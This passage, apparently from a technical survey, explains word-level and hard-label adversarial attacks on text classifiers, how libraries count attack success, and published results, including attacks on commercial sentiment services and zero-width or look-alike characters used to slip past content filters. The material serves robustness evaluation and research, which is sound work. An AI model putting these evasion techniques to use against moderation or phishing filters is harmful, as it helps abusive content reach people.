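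Some newer attacks change how words are ranked. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) aims to reduce the initial queries, normally one per word, which are a particular problem for long texts. Its replacement step simply tries WordNet synonyms. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) ranks words by how much they raise the probability of what it calls the farthest label. It uses the same measure to choose synonyms, such as "abhor" for "hate".

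### Searching several combinations at once

Suppose that exactly one of the 23 versions in the failed run, "A lovely film with a clever screenplay", changes the label. TextFooler can't find it, because "lovely" didn't lower the probability on its own and the attack moved on. Plain greedy search can't find it either, because it would choose "smart" in the first round, as the best single swap, and never go back to "clever".

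**Beam search** keeps the b best versions after each round. Suppose "movie" alone gives 93% and "screenplay" alone 95%. With b = 3, the search keeps the versions with "smart" (90%), "movie" (93%) and "lovely" (94%), and in the second round it adds "screenplay" to "lovely" and succeeds. With b = 2, it would have dropped "lovely". HotFlip uses beam search, and so does BeamAttack, an attack on misinformation classifiers. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) extends BeamAttack so that it can delete words as well as swap them, and can rank words with LIME, which estimates each word's influence by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. The search continues until it has a set number of successful versions, which helps to avoid needless changes.

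**The genetic algorithm** of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, works with a population of 60 altered texts. It creates each one with a routine called Perturb, which picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. Perturb takes up to eight neighbours, keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. Each generation then proceeds as follows:

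1. Score every text by the probability of the wrong label. If the best text gets that label, stop.
2. Copy the best text unchanged into the next generation.
3. For each of the other 59 places, draw two parents, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be drawn. Build a child by taking each word from one parent or the other at random.
4. Apply Perturb to the child.

If one parent contains "lovely" and the other "screenplay", a child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both. The attack fails if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations, or if it would have to change more than 20% of the words in a film review. TextAttack's version uses the same population size and number of generations.

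*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) modifies this algorithm in an evolutionary attack called GAversary. The attack stores each member of the population as a list of edits, such as "position 2: apples", instead of a full text. Each member starts with up to five edits instead of one. A child inherits each of its parents' edits with a probability of one half, and a mutation can add a new edit or replace an earlier one. To find substitutes for a word, GAversary hides it and looks for words whose embeddings suit the four words on either side, whereas Alzantot and colleagues look for neighbours of the word itself.

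GAversary picks words at random, skipping stopwords, instead of ranking them by importance, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. It has no part-of-speech or similarity constraint, and its score has no penalty for extra edits, so the search does not favour small changes. The paper gives the population size as 60 in the text and 20 in its list of settings, which makes the settings hard to reproduce.

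**Particle swarm optimization** also maintains a population, usually of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds, but each text has a memory. In Zang, Qi and colleagues' *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), each "particle" is a version of the sentence that starts with one random swap. It remembers the best version it has been so far, and all particles know the best version that any of them has found. Every word position has a velocity v, which the attack updates as

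v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)].

Here x is the current word, p is the word at that position in the particle's own best version, and g is the word there in the best version overall. I is 1 if the two words being compared match and −1 if they don't. The weight ω falls from 0.8 towards 0.2, so past velocity counts for less as the search goes on. When a particle moves towards one of the best versions, it copies each word with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The signs as printed make copying least likely where the words differ, which is probably a misprint.

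During the search, the probability that a particle moves towards its own best version falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability that it moves towards the overall best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather later. After each move, a random mutation may swap another word. Mutations become rarer as more of a text's words differ from the original, and stop once half have changed.

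The table shows how many queries each search needs for the ten-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, based on the descriptions and query-count formulas in Yoo and colleagues. These are rough upper limits, since a search stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Search method | Most queries needed |
|---|---|
| Greedy with importance ranking | 90 |
| Plain greedy | 440 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 2,960 |
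| Genetic algorithm, 60 texts, 20 generations | 9,600 |
| Particle swarm, 60 texts, 20 rounds | 96,000 |
| Every version | 3,486,784,400 |

The language-model filter of Alzantot and colleagues would roughly halve the figure for the genetic algorithm. Particle swarm takes so much computation because Yoo and colleagues' version scores every possible swap for every particle before picking one.

### When the attacker sees only the label

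None of these searches works well without probabilities. In the film review, no single deletion changed the label, so an attacker who saw only labels would have measured the same importance for every word: zero. Most hard-label attacks therefore begin with a heavily altered text that already fools the model and work back towards the original. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* introduced this approach for text:

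1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one after another, until the label changes. Give up after replacing 30% of the words.
2. Put each original word back on its own and note which restorations leave the label wrong. Sort these by how similar the restored text is to the original.
3. Restore the words in that order, and stop just before the label becomes correct again.
4. Use a genetic algorithm to find better synonyms for the words that are still changed.

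In the last step, the algorithm scores each version by its similarity to the original and discards any that the model classifies correctly. Score-based attacks instead search for versions that lower the model's probability for the correct class, and they use similarity as a filter.

Suppose an attack without the 30% limit turns the review into "A quaint flick with a cunning scenario", and the label changes to "negative" only after the fourth swap. Of the four original words, only "charming" changes the label back to "positive" when restored by itself. The attack then restores "film" and "script" in turn, and the label stays "negative". Restoring "clever" as well makes it "positive", so the attack undoes that step and ends with "A quaint film with a cunning script". This took 12 queries: one for the original, four for the random swaps, four for the separate restorations and three for the restorations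 in order.

Several later attacks use the same kind of random start. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *SSPAttack* that this start alone determines the model's accuracy after the attack, because the later steps only make a successful text more similar to the original. Two attacks with the same start can therefore have identical success rates even if one has a much better search. The better search instead improves the number of changed words and the similarity scores.

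Most later work tries to replace the genetic algorithm, which uses many queries to maintain its population. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues) keeps a single altered text and describes it by a matrix P. Each row of P is the difference between the embedding of a substitute and that of the original word. The attack minimizes a weighted sum of three terms: the negative of the sentence similarity, the squared lengths of the rows, and a penalty that pushes whole rows to zero, which restores the original words. To estimate which way to move, it adds random noise to P, turns the result back into words and checks whether the similarity rose or fell. It builds each new text from the original, making the largest changes first and stopping as soon as the label is wrong.

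*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the restoration step by choosing the next word afresh after every restoration, since each restored word alters the text and an order fixed in advance soon goes out of date. It always restores the word that brings the text closest to the original while the label stays wrong. To improve the remaining substitutes, it samples a few synonyms and uses the best one to guide its choice among the rest, instead of querying the classifier with every synonym. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds a kind of importance ranking from labels alone, estimating each word's importance from the label changes that earlier swaps caused during the same attack.

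Restoring words also helps when the attacker prepares a text on substitute models. *SEP-Attack* (2026) first swaps more words than the permitted distance from the original allows, then restores the least important ones until the text is within the limit.

### Hard-label searches from 2026

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object that earlier hard-label attacks, much like TextFooler, settle one position at a time and don't return to it. Their attack starts from the usual random text but can change the same position repeatedly. It proposes a random synonym at one of the positions that the random start changed. It then scores the proposal on similarity, the number of changed words, grammar, fluency and how often changes at that position have led to a wrong label so far. LBA accepts or rejects the proposal partly by chance, with better proposals more likely to be accepted, and queries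 the model only if it accepts. The procedure is adapted from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complicated to compute directly. LBA's smallest budget for short film reviews is 50 queries, including those for the random start.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PivotAttack* that starting from a text far from the original wastes queries and damages the text. Their attack starts with the original and looks for a small group of words that, if kept, should preserve the predicted label when the other words are randomly masked. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" alone isn't enough, but "great" and "character" together are. The attack builds the group one word at a time, using a multi-armed bandit method (a way of choosing between options with unknown payoffs) to focus its queries on the candidates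 that are hardest to tell apart. Once it has the group, it tries synonyms for those words.

This finds words that matter in combination, which deleting one word at a time can miss. PivotAttack starts by masking words at random and abandons the text if the label almost never changes, so it can fail without trying any synonyms.

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) looks for a good order in which to run existing attacks, without changing how each one searches. It starts with seven hard-label attacks, including TextHoaxer, HQA-Attack and SSPAttack, and considers all 210 ordered chains of three different attacks. An evolutionary algorithm tests chains on 100 film reviews to find one with a high success rate and few changed words. The chosen chain is then used on other models and datasets without further tuning. Each attack in the chain starts again from the original text with whatever remains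 of a shared query budget, so if the first attack uses up the budget, the other two never run. The chain stops at the first acceptable success. Part of the benefit may come from having more than one random start.

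## How attack success is counted

The meaning of a success rate depends on the attack's goal function. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* lists several for classifiers, and an attack can satisfy some of them without making the model give a wrong answer.

### Goal functions for classifiers

Most recipes for classifiers use the untargeted goal, which requires only that the correct label no longer has the highest probability. To guide the search, TextAttack gives each altered text the score

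1 − P(correct label).

If the classifier rates a positive review 94% positive, the score starts at 0.06. With two labels, the classifier's answer changes once the score passes 0.5. With four labels, even a score of 0.7 may not change the answer, because the correct label still has 30% and the other three might have about 23% each. For a model that returns a single number instead of a category, the attack succeeds when the number is off by at least 0.5.

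"Correct" here means that the model's answer matches the label in the dataset. If a review is mislabeled and the model gives the right label, the library counts the model's answer as a mistake and skips the review.

The untargeted goal has an optional threshold. If it is set, the attack succeeds when the probability of the correct label falls below it, whether or not the predicted label changes. For a classifier with K labels, a threshold of 1/K or lower guarantees a wrong answer, because some other label must then have a probability above 1/K. A higher threshold doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a news classifier gives the correct label, "business", a probability of 0.38 and three other topics 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12, an attack with a threshold of 0.4 has succeeded even though the classifier still labels the story "business".

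A threshold also changes which inputs the library attacks, because it skips any input that already meets the goal. At a threshold of 0.7, it skips a review that the model classifies correctly with 65% confidence. At 0.2, it attacks a review that the model already misclassifies if the correct label still has a probability of 35%. A success rate from such a run isn't comparable with one from a run without a threshold.

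The targeted goal requires the model to rank one particular label highest, and the score is that label's probability. TextAttack's code for this goal, TargetedClassification, also treats the goal as complete when the input's true label is the target. If the target is "sport", every sports story meets the goal before the attack changes a word, even one that the model has labelled "business". This condition is probably there so that the library skips sports stories, since forcing a correct answer gains nothing. But the same line of code decides what counts as a success, so if a user turned skipping off, every sports story would presumably count as a success whatever the model predicted.

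A variant called TargetedStrict drops the extra condition and looks only at the model's answer. This means it can count correcting the model's mistake as a success. If the target is "sport" and the model has labelled a sports story "business", the attack tries to get the story labelled "sport" and succeeds if it does. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to leave out inputs that truly belong to the target category.

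Unlike attacks that try to change the predicted label, input reduction removes as many words as it can while the label stays the same. The default goal is to leave one word. TextAttack's cited source for the idea is a 2018 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Suppose a classifier still labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive when only one word remains. The attack counts as a success whether that word is "the", which is no evidence for the label, or "perfect", which makes the label reasonable. Interpreting a high success rate therefore requires checking which words were left.

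An attack using the LogitSum goal function aims to lower the sum of the logits, the raw scores that the softmax layer converts into probabilities. Subtracting the same amount from every logit lowers the sum but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an attack can reach this goal without changing the model's answer. TextAttack's documentation describes the hard-label goal function as maximizing similarity, but in the code it has the same success test as the untargeted goal and, for classifiers, the same score, which uses a probability that a hard-label attacker can't see.

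### From success rate to accuracy under attack

Suppose a researcher runs an ordinary untargeted attack on N inputs. Clean accuracy, A, is the share that the model classifies correctly before the attack. The library attempts only those A × N inputs. The attack success rate, s, is the share of attempts that succeed, so A × N × (1 − s) inputs are still correct at the end. Dividing by N gives

accuracy under attack = A(1 − s).

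The total error under attack is everything else:

1 − A(1 − s) = (1 − A) + As.

The first term is the model's ordinary error and the second is the damage done by the attack.

TextAttack's documentation includes an example run on 200 short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The attack, DeepWordBug, misspells words to fool an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Outcome | Reviews | Share of attempts | Share of all inputs |
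|---|---|---|---|
| Already wrong, so skipped | 43 | – | 21.5% |
| Attacked and flipped | 128 | 81.5% | 64.0% |
| Attacked and still correct | 29 | 18.5% | 14.5% |

Clean accuracy is 157/200, or 78.5%, and the success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%. The formula gives an accuracy under attack of 0.785 × (1 − 0.815) = 0.145, which matches the 29 of 200 reviews still classified correctly. The total error under attack is 171/200, or 85.5%, but the attack caused only 64 percentage points of it.

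The page mistakenly refers to "the 157 successful attacks" when it gives other statistics. There were 157 attempts, and only 128 succeeded.

Success rate and accuracy under attack can rank two models differently. Suppose one model has a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack succeeds on 80% of attempts, leaving 19% of all inputs correctly classified. A second model has a clean accuracy of 75% and the attack succeeds on 76% of attempts, leaving 18%. The attack succeeds less often against the second model, but the first classifies slightly more inputs correctly under attack. The two success rates also come from different sets of inputs, because the attack skips reviews that a model already misclassifies, and the less accurate model misclassifies many of the difficult ones. To compare how easily the attack changes each model's answers, it is better to use only the inputs that both models classify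 correctly.

The formula works only if the attack attempts every input the model classifies correctly and no others. It fails for goals with a threshold, and often for targeted attacks with more than two labels. If the target is "sport", the library also attacks a business story the model has misclassified as science, because the model hasn't labelled it "sport".

### Different denominators

OpenAttack instead divides the number of successes by the number of inputs the user supplies, and counts a success whenever the attack returns an altered text. If someone supplied the same 200 reviews and the attack returned nothing for the 43 that the classifier already got wrong, the success rate would be 64%. If the user removed those 43 beforehand, the rate would be 81.5%. The summary labels the denominator "Total Attacked Instances" in both cases, so a reader has to find out which inputs the user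 supplied.

*Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification*, from the SecML-Torch library for testing machine-learning models, defines the success rate of an untargeted attack as 1 minus the accuracy on the attacked inputs. Under this definition, the 43 reviews that the classifier had already misclassified count as successes unless the attack happens to correct them, and the success rate is 85.5%. An attack that did nothing would score 21.5% against this classifier.

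SecML-Torch's targeted success rate is the share of all inputs that the model assigns the target label, including inputs whose correct label is already the target. On news stories divided equally among four topics, an attack that changes nothing would have a 25% success rate against a perfect classifier.

Armory, another testing toolkit, reports each measure twice for targeted attacks, once against the true labels and once against the target labels (*Measurement Overview*). A single rate isn't enough because the defence and the attack can both fail, for example when an attacker wants a business story labelled "sport" and the model labels it "science".

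Names for accuracy vary too. HEART's *Glossary*, which comes with an open-source robustness library, uses "robust accuracy" for accuracy on all samples after an attack, and "adversarial accuracy" for accuracy after an attack on only the samples that the model first classified correctly. For the film reviews, robust accuracy is 14.5% and adversarial accuracy is 18.5%. Another entry in the glossary defines robust accuracy as accuracy on the adversarial examples created by an attack, which would be zero for every model if it included only the successful examples.

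Applied to the film-review run, the definitions give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TextAttack, success rate | 128/157 | 81.5% |
| OpenAttack, success rate with all 200 supplied and nothing returned for the 43 | 128/200 | 64.0% |
| SecML-Torch, success rate if the 43 stay wrong | 171/200 | 85.5% |
| HEART, robust accuracy | 29/200 | 14.5% |
| HEART, adversarial accuracy | 29/157 | 18.5% |

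The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the general formula, successful attacks divided by attempts, but does not specify whether an input the model already gets wrong counts as an attempt. In this run, the success rate is 81.5% if the 43 such inputs are excluded, 64.0% if they count as attempts, and 85.5% if they also count as successes. The differences are smaller for a very accurate model. With 98% clean accuracy and the same 81.5% success rate on inputs the model originally gets right, the three rates would be 81.5%, 79.9% and 81.9%.

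### How precise the rate is

A run on 200 reviews is a sample, and another 200 reviews would give a somewhat different rate. The usual approximation for the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n),

where n is the number of attempts. With s = 0.815 and n = 157 this comes to about 6 percentage points, so the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 88%. For accuracy under attack, the sample is all 200 reviews and the margin is about 5 points either way.

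Small runs have much wider margins of error. The example commands on TextAttack's package page include one with 100 inputs and one with 20. This LSTM would classify about 16 of 20 reviews correctly, leaving about 16 to attack, and a success rate of 80% on 16 attempts has a margin of roughly 20 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many attempts. Reducing the margin on the film-review result to 3 points would take about 640 attempts.

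The margin of error accounts only for which reviews were sampled. DeepWordBug picks letters at random, so a second run on the same reviews could also flip a different number of them. The margin also doesn't account for poorly chosen constraints, which can change the success rate much more than sampling error does.

When two attacks run on the same inputs, comparing their separate margins of error ignores which inputs each attack flipped. Suppose one attack flips 128 of the 157 reviews and another flips 120, a gap of 5 points, well inside the margins. If the first attack flipped all of the second's 120 and eight more, their results differ on only eight reviews, all in the first attack's favor. If the attacks were evenly matched, all eight would favor the same attack less than 1% of the time. If instead the first attack alone flipped 28 reviews and the second alone flipped 20, the same gap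 could easily be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two success rates.

### Counting several attacks together

A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe, since a different search or list of synonyms might have changed the classifier's prediction. Evaluators can instead run several attacks and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds. SecML-Torch includes a measure that counts a prediction as correct only if it stays correct under every attack. Fibber, a toolkit that evaluates paraphrased versions of a text, also uses the worst case by default when combining results.

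In an invented continuation of the film-review run, a second attack flips 110 of the 157 reviews, fewer than DeepWordBug did, but 12 of those are among the 29 that DeepWordBug failed to flip. Together the attacks flip 140 reviews, which raises the success rate from 81.5% to 89.2% and lowers accuracy under attack from 14.5% to 8.5%.

The combined rate can never be lower than that of the best single attack. How much higher it is depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap. If the two attacks failed independently, both would fail on only about nine reviews, but usually some texts are hard for every attack because the model classifies them with very high confidence.

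Counting a text as broken if any attack in a set fools the model comes closer to measuring what robustness ought to mean, which is that no permitted change to the text produces a wrong answer. Accuracy under the set is still only an upper limit on robustness, because there may be successful changes that none of the attacks tried. The combined success rate goes up as attacks are added or a randomized attack is repeated, so two models' results are comparable only if both faced the same attacks, run the same number of times. The combined result is also only as strict as the loosest constraints in the set. If TextFooler is run with a strict similarity threshold alongside PWWS, which has none, a review counts as broken even if the only text that fooled the model was one of PWWS's least faithful rewrites.

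### Words, queries, similarity and perplexity

A success rate doesn't measure how much the attack changed the text or how many times it queried the classifier, so papers usually report other measures too.

The simplest measure of how much an attack changes a text is the share of words changed. In the film-review run it was 15.5%, or about three words in an average review of 19 words. This measure treats all words and all changes alike. A one-letter misspelling counts the same as replacing "good" with "bad", so the measure is of little use for comparing a spelling attack with a synonym attack.

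The number of queries measures the cost to the attacker. The run averaged 32.7.

Similarity scores compare the altered text with the original. TextAttack can calculate them with two sentence encoders, or with BERTScore and METEOR, which match up the words of the two texts. If an attack used a sentence encoder to reject altered texts that score below a threshold, a high average from the same encoder mostly reflects that threshold. An encoder that the attack didn't use is a better check, and asking human readers is better still.

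Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, as a rough stand-in for fluency. For a text of n words it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability that the language model gives to the i-th word. If each word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Since some texts are harder to predict than others to begin with, Fibber divides the perplexity of the altered text by that of the original. A ratio of 1 means that the change made the text no less predictable.

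Misspellings sharply raise perplexity, whereas attacks such as BAE have an advantage on this measure because they choose words to which a language model assigns high probability. Replacing "good" with "bad" may hardly change perplexity, even though it reverses the meaning.

### Averages over successes only

Researchers usually average the number of changed words and the similarity to the original text over successful attacks only, because a failed attack produces no altered text that fools the model. This favours attacks that succeed only on easy texts.

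Suppose attacks A and B both target the same 100 reviews, each ten words long. A flips 50 of them by changing one word in each. B flips the same 50, also by changing one word in each, and flips the other 50 by changing four. Averaged over successes, A changes 10% of the words and B changes 25%. B looks worse, although it did exactly as well as A on every review that A could flip. Averages of similarity and perplexity over successes have the same bias, which affects any comparison between a strict attack and a loose one. Stricter constraints improve the altered texts, but they also remove difficult inputs from the average, so the average alone can't show how much of the difference comes from each effect.

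Failed attempts also use queries, and software packages differ on whether to include them in the average. TextAttack's code averages over all attempts, including failures, so the 32.7 queries in the film-review run are probably an average over all 157 attempts. That may be why the number appears in the sentence about successful attacks. OpenAttack averages over every input supplied. *Robustness metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for image models, defines its average over successes only.

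Including failed attempts can change the average query count a great deal. If 80 attempts succeed after 30 queries each and 20 fail after 200 each, the average is 30 over successes and 64 over all attempts. An attacker who wants one working text and doesn't mind which might care more about the total number of queries divided by the number of successes, which is 80.

The averages in a single OpenAttack summary can cover different sets of inputs. The average number of queries covers all inputs, but the average for any other measure leaves out inputs for which that measure returns no value. If a similarity score has no value for failed attacks, for example, the average similarity excludes those attacks while the average number of queries includes them.

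One way to avoid the bias is to compare attacks only on the inputs that both flipped. In the example, A and B would then tie at 10%. This comparison is fair but ignores B's extra successes.

It is better to show how the success rate grows with effort than to report a single average. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* recommends this, measuring effort by the size of the change or the number of queries. For image models, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) describes curves of accuracy and attack success against the size of the permitted change. The evaluation searches for the smallest change that works on each image, using a coarse search and then a binary search.

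Text has no equally smooth scale, but the number of changed words can be used instead. With at most one changed word, A and B both flip 50% of the reviews. With up to four, A stays at 50% and B reaches 100%. B never flips fewer reviews than A, although the averages suggested that A was better. A greedy search may change more words than it needs to, so a curve of success against changed words depends on the attack as much as on the model.

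Success rate can also be plotted against the number of queries. A success rate reported without a query budget gives only the final point on that curve, and TextAttack sets no budget by default. Two attacks that both end at 80% can have very different success rates after 50 queries, which may be all that a commercial service would allow.

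## What automated attack runs have found

### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

In 2019, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each of seven datasets. *BERT-Attack*, published in 2020, compared its attack with TextFooler on the same samples. The table gives the main results for sentiment classifiers. The success rates follow from the formula A(1 − s), so they leave out reviews the model already got wrong.

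| Attack | Victim | Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | LSTM | Long film reviews | 89.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.1% | 666 |
| TextFooler | BERT | Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| TextFooler | BERT | Long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | Long film reviews | 90.9% | 11.4% | 87.5% | 4.4% | 454 |
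| TextFooler | BERT | Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 6.6% | 93.1% | 12.8% | 743 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 5.1% | 94.7% | 4.1% | 273 |

The Yelp figures for TextFooler come from the later comparison. Jin and colleagues report slightly different ones, and they give the starting accuracy as 97.0% in their table but 95.6% in their text.

BERT was more resistant to attack than the older LSTM but still got most reviews wrong. BERT-Attack's main advantage over TextFooler is efficiency. On long film reviews, it used 60% fewer queries and changed about nine words per review instead of 13, but it fooled BERT on only 22 more reviews out of 1,000. In the same comparison, the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on these reviews to 45.7%. That figure comes from only 50 reviews, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points.

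An overall success rate can hide a large difference between labels. On fake-news articles, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model label a real article fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article real. Someone who runs a fake-news filter probably cares more about fake articles passing as real, and the overall rate overstates that risk.

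Jin and colleagues also took altered long film reviews that had fooled one model and gave them to two others, which classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. Most of the altered reviews therefore exploited a weakness specific to one model. On altered short sentence pairs, the other models got only 49% to 68% right, so a larger share of those attacks fooled them too.

### Attacks on commercial services

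Commercial services were an early target because many return a confidence score with each label, which is all a score-based attack needs. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacked nine online sentiment services and a downloadable model from Facebook.

TextBugger first sends each sentence of a review to the classification service separately. It discards sentences whose label differs from that of the whole review and starts with the sentence whose label the service is most confident about. It ranks the words in that sentence by deleting them one at a time. It then tries five kinds of edit on each word and keeps the one that most lowers the service's confidence in the original label. The altered review must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.

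| Service | Accuracy before, long film reviews | Success rate, long film reviews | Words changed | Success rate, short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 86.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 98.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 96.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 95.7% |

For Amazon's service, 1.2% is two or three words in a review of average length. In one example, the service rated a review 100% negative. The attack put a zero in "Unfortunately", swapped a letter of "terrible" for a look-alike and split "weak" into "wea k", and the rating became 89% positive. These changes would hardly confuse a reader. The results tables omit both the number of reviews and the denominator, so it is hard to know how much to trust a success rate of 100%.

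Choosing the edits carefully made a large difference to the success rate. DeepWordBug, which picks its edits at random, changed 10% of the words in long reviews and succeeded 34.5% to 68.1% of the time against these four services.

Attackers can also use invisible characters against a service from outside. The Bad Characters attack by Boucher and colleagues needs only the model's outputs. According to *Fact-Saboteurs*, it uses an evolutionary search to lower the correct label's score within a limited number of changes, and people could use it to get past content moderation. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a simpler attack that inserts zero-width characters into a sentence to target popular text-analysis services, and lists 24 characters that would work.

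Criminals were using zero-width characters to evade filters before researchers used them to attack classifiers. In late 2018, the security company Avanan found phishing emails that got past Microsoft's protections in Office 365 because they had these characters inside their malicious web addresses.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problems in the next version. The success rates therefore describe the services as they were in 2018 and are poor evidence that the companies' current models are either vulnerable or robust.

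### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that at least one permitted change makes the model give a different answer, but a failed attack may have missed such a change. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on robustness, and establishing a lower limit requires a mathematical proof.

A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Jin and colleagues ran two versions of TextFooler on BERT, with the same filters and the same share of words changed. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 11.5% when the attack ranked the words by importance and 68.3% when it picked them at random.

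In June 2026, Singh and colleagues compared three attacks, including their own evolutionary attack, GAversary. The models they attacked included one BERT model trained on short film reviews, with about 1,000 test reviews, and another trained on news stories, with about 7,600 test stories.

| Attack | Accuracy, film reviews | Words changed | Queries | Accuracy, news stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
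| None | 84.2% | – | – | 95.1% |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% |

Against the same classifier of film reviews, success rates range from 29% for A2T to 77% for GAversary. The difference comes partly from the attacks' search methods and partly from their constraints on allowed changes. GAversary has no similarity constraint, so it can use changes that the other two attacks must reject. Singh and colleagues recommend it when finding weaknesses matters more than staying faithful to the original text.

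The model looks much more robust on news, but this result also depends on the attack. BAE flipped about 14% of the stories that BERT first classified correctly. In 2019, TextFooler flipped about 87% against another BERT model trained on the same news dataset. The two attacks use different candidate words and constraints, so the gap doesn't mean that classifiers improved between 2019 and 2026.

Testing too few altered texts can also make a model look more robust than it is. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Their beam search tests 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 texts per input. They found that smaller searches overstated the models' robustness. These models aren't classifiers, but the same problem affects any search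 that stops early.

### When extreme confidence hides a weakness

A search can also fail because the model's probabilities don't indicate which edits to try next. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Some models instead have nearly 100% confidence on almost every input, including the ones they get wrong.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect deliberately. Dividing all of a classifier's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by a number T, called the temperature, changes its confidence. With two labels, if d is the correct label's logit minus the other one's, the probability of the correct label is

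P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

Suppose d is 4 for the original review and a swap lowers it to 2. At T = 1, the probability falls from 98.2% to 88.1%, so the attack can detect that the swap helped. At T = 0.1, the probabilities before and after the swap are below 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁹. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, both round to exactly 1, so the attack detects no improvement and discards a useful swap.

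Changing the temperature never changes which label has the highest probability, so any altered review that fools the model at T = 1 also fools it at T = 0.1, and the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. Raina and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on short film reviews, using TextAttack's default settings. Its clean accuracy was 89.0% at either temperature, but its measured accuracy under attack rose sharply when the temperature changed.

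| Attack | Accuracy under attack, normal confidence | Accuracy under attack, extreme confidence |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% |

TextFooler's success rate fell from 80% to 39%, entirely because its search failed. Extremely low confidence had a weaker effect. When the model assigned each label a probability of almost exactly 50%, its accuracy under TextFooler was 21.0%.

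Training can accidentally make a model look more robust than it is. Raina and colleagues traced this to a gradient-rescaling step in one method of adversarial training (training a model on attacks). When they added the step to ordinary training, the model became overconfident and its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%. A developer could easily have reported this as a successful defence.

An evaluator who has the logits can fix this by dividing them by a larger temperature T before the attack begins, which spreads the probabilities out again without changing any label. Raina and colleagues found that even simple recalibration removed most of the apparent robustness, and searching for the temperature that helps the attack most removed nearly all of it. They recommend doing this in every robustness evaluation. An outside attacker can do the same with the reported probabilities if the service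 gives enough decimal places.

A hard-label attack is another check. Temperature doesn't change the predicted labels, so the results should be the same at every setting. If a model resists score-based attacks but not hard-label ones, its confidence scores are a likely reason.

### Arabic sentiment classifiers

Most of these runs used English text, but attacks on other languages can exploit features that English lacks. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five BERT-style models that classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. The test set had about 1,080 tweets. The table gives each model's accuracy before the attacks and under five of the six attacks tried.

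| Model | Before | Added vowel marks | Look-alike letters | Synonyms | Changed conjunctions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 81% | 36% | 14% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 60% | 97.5% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 22% |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 87% | 45% | 48% | 47.8% | 83% | 28% |
| XLM-T (multilingual) | 94% | 65% | 73% | 50% | 55% | 11% |

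These are accuracies, so they include tweets that the models already misclassified. Alajmi and colleagues leave those tweets out when they calculate success rates.

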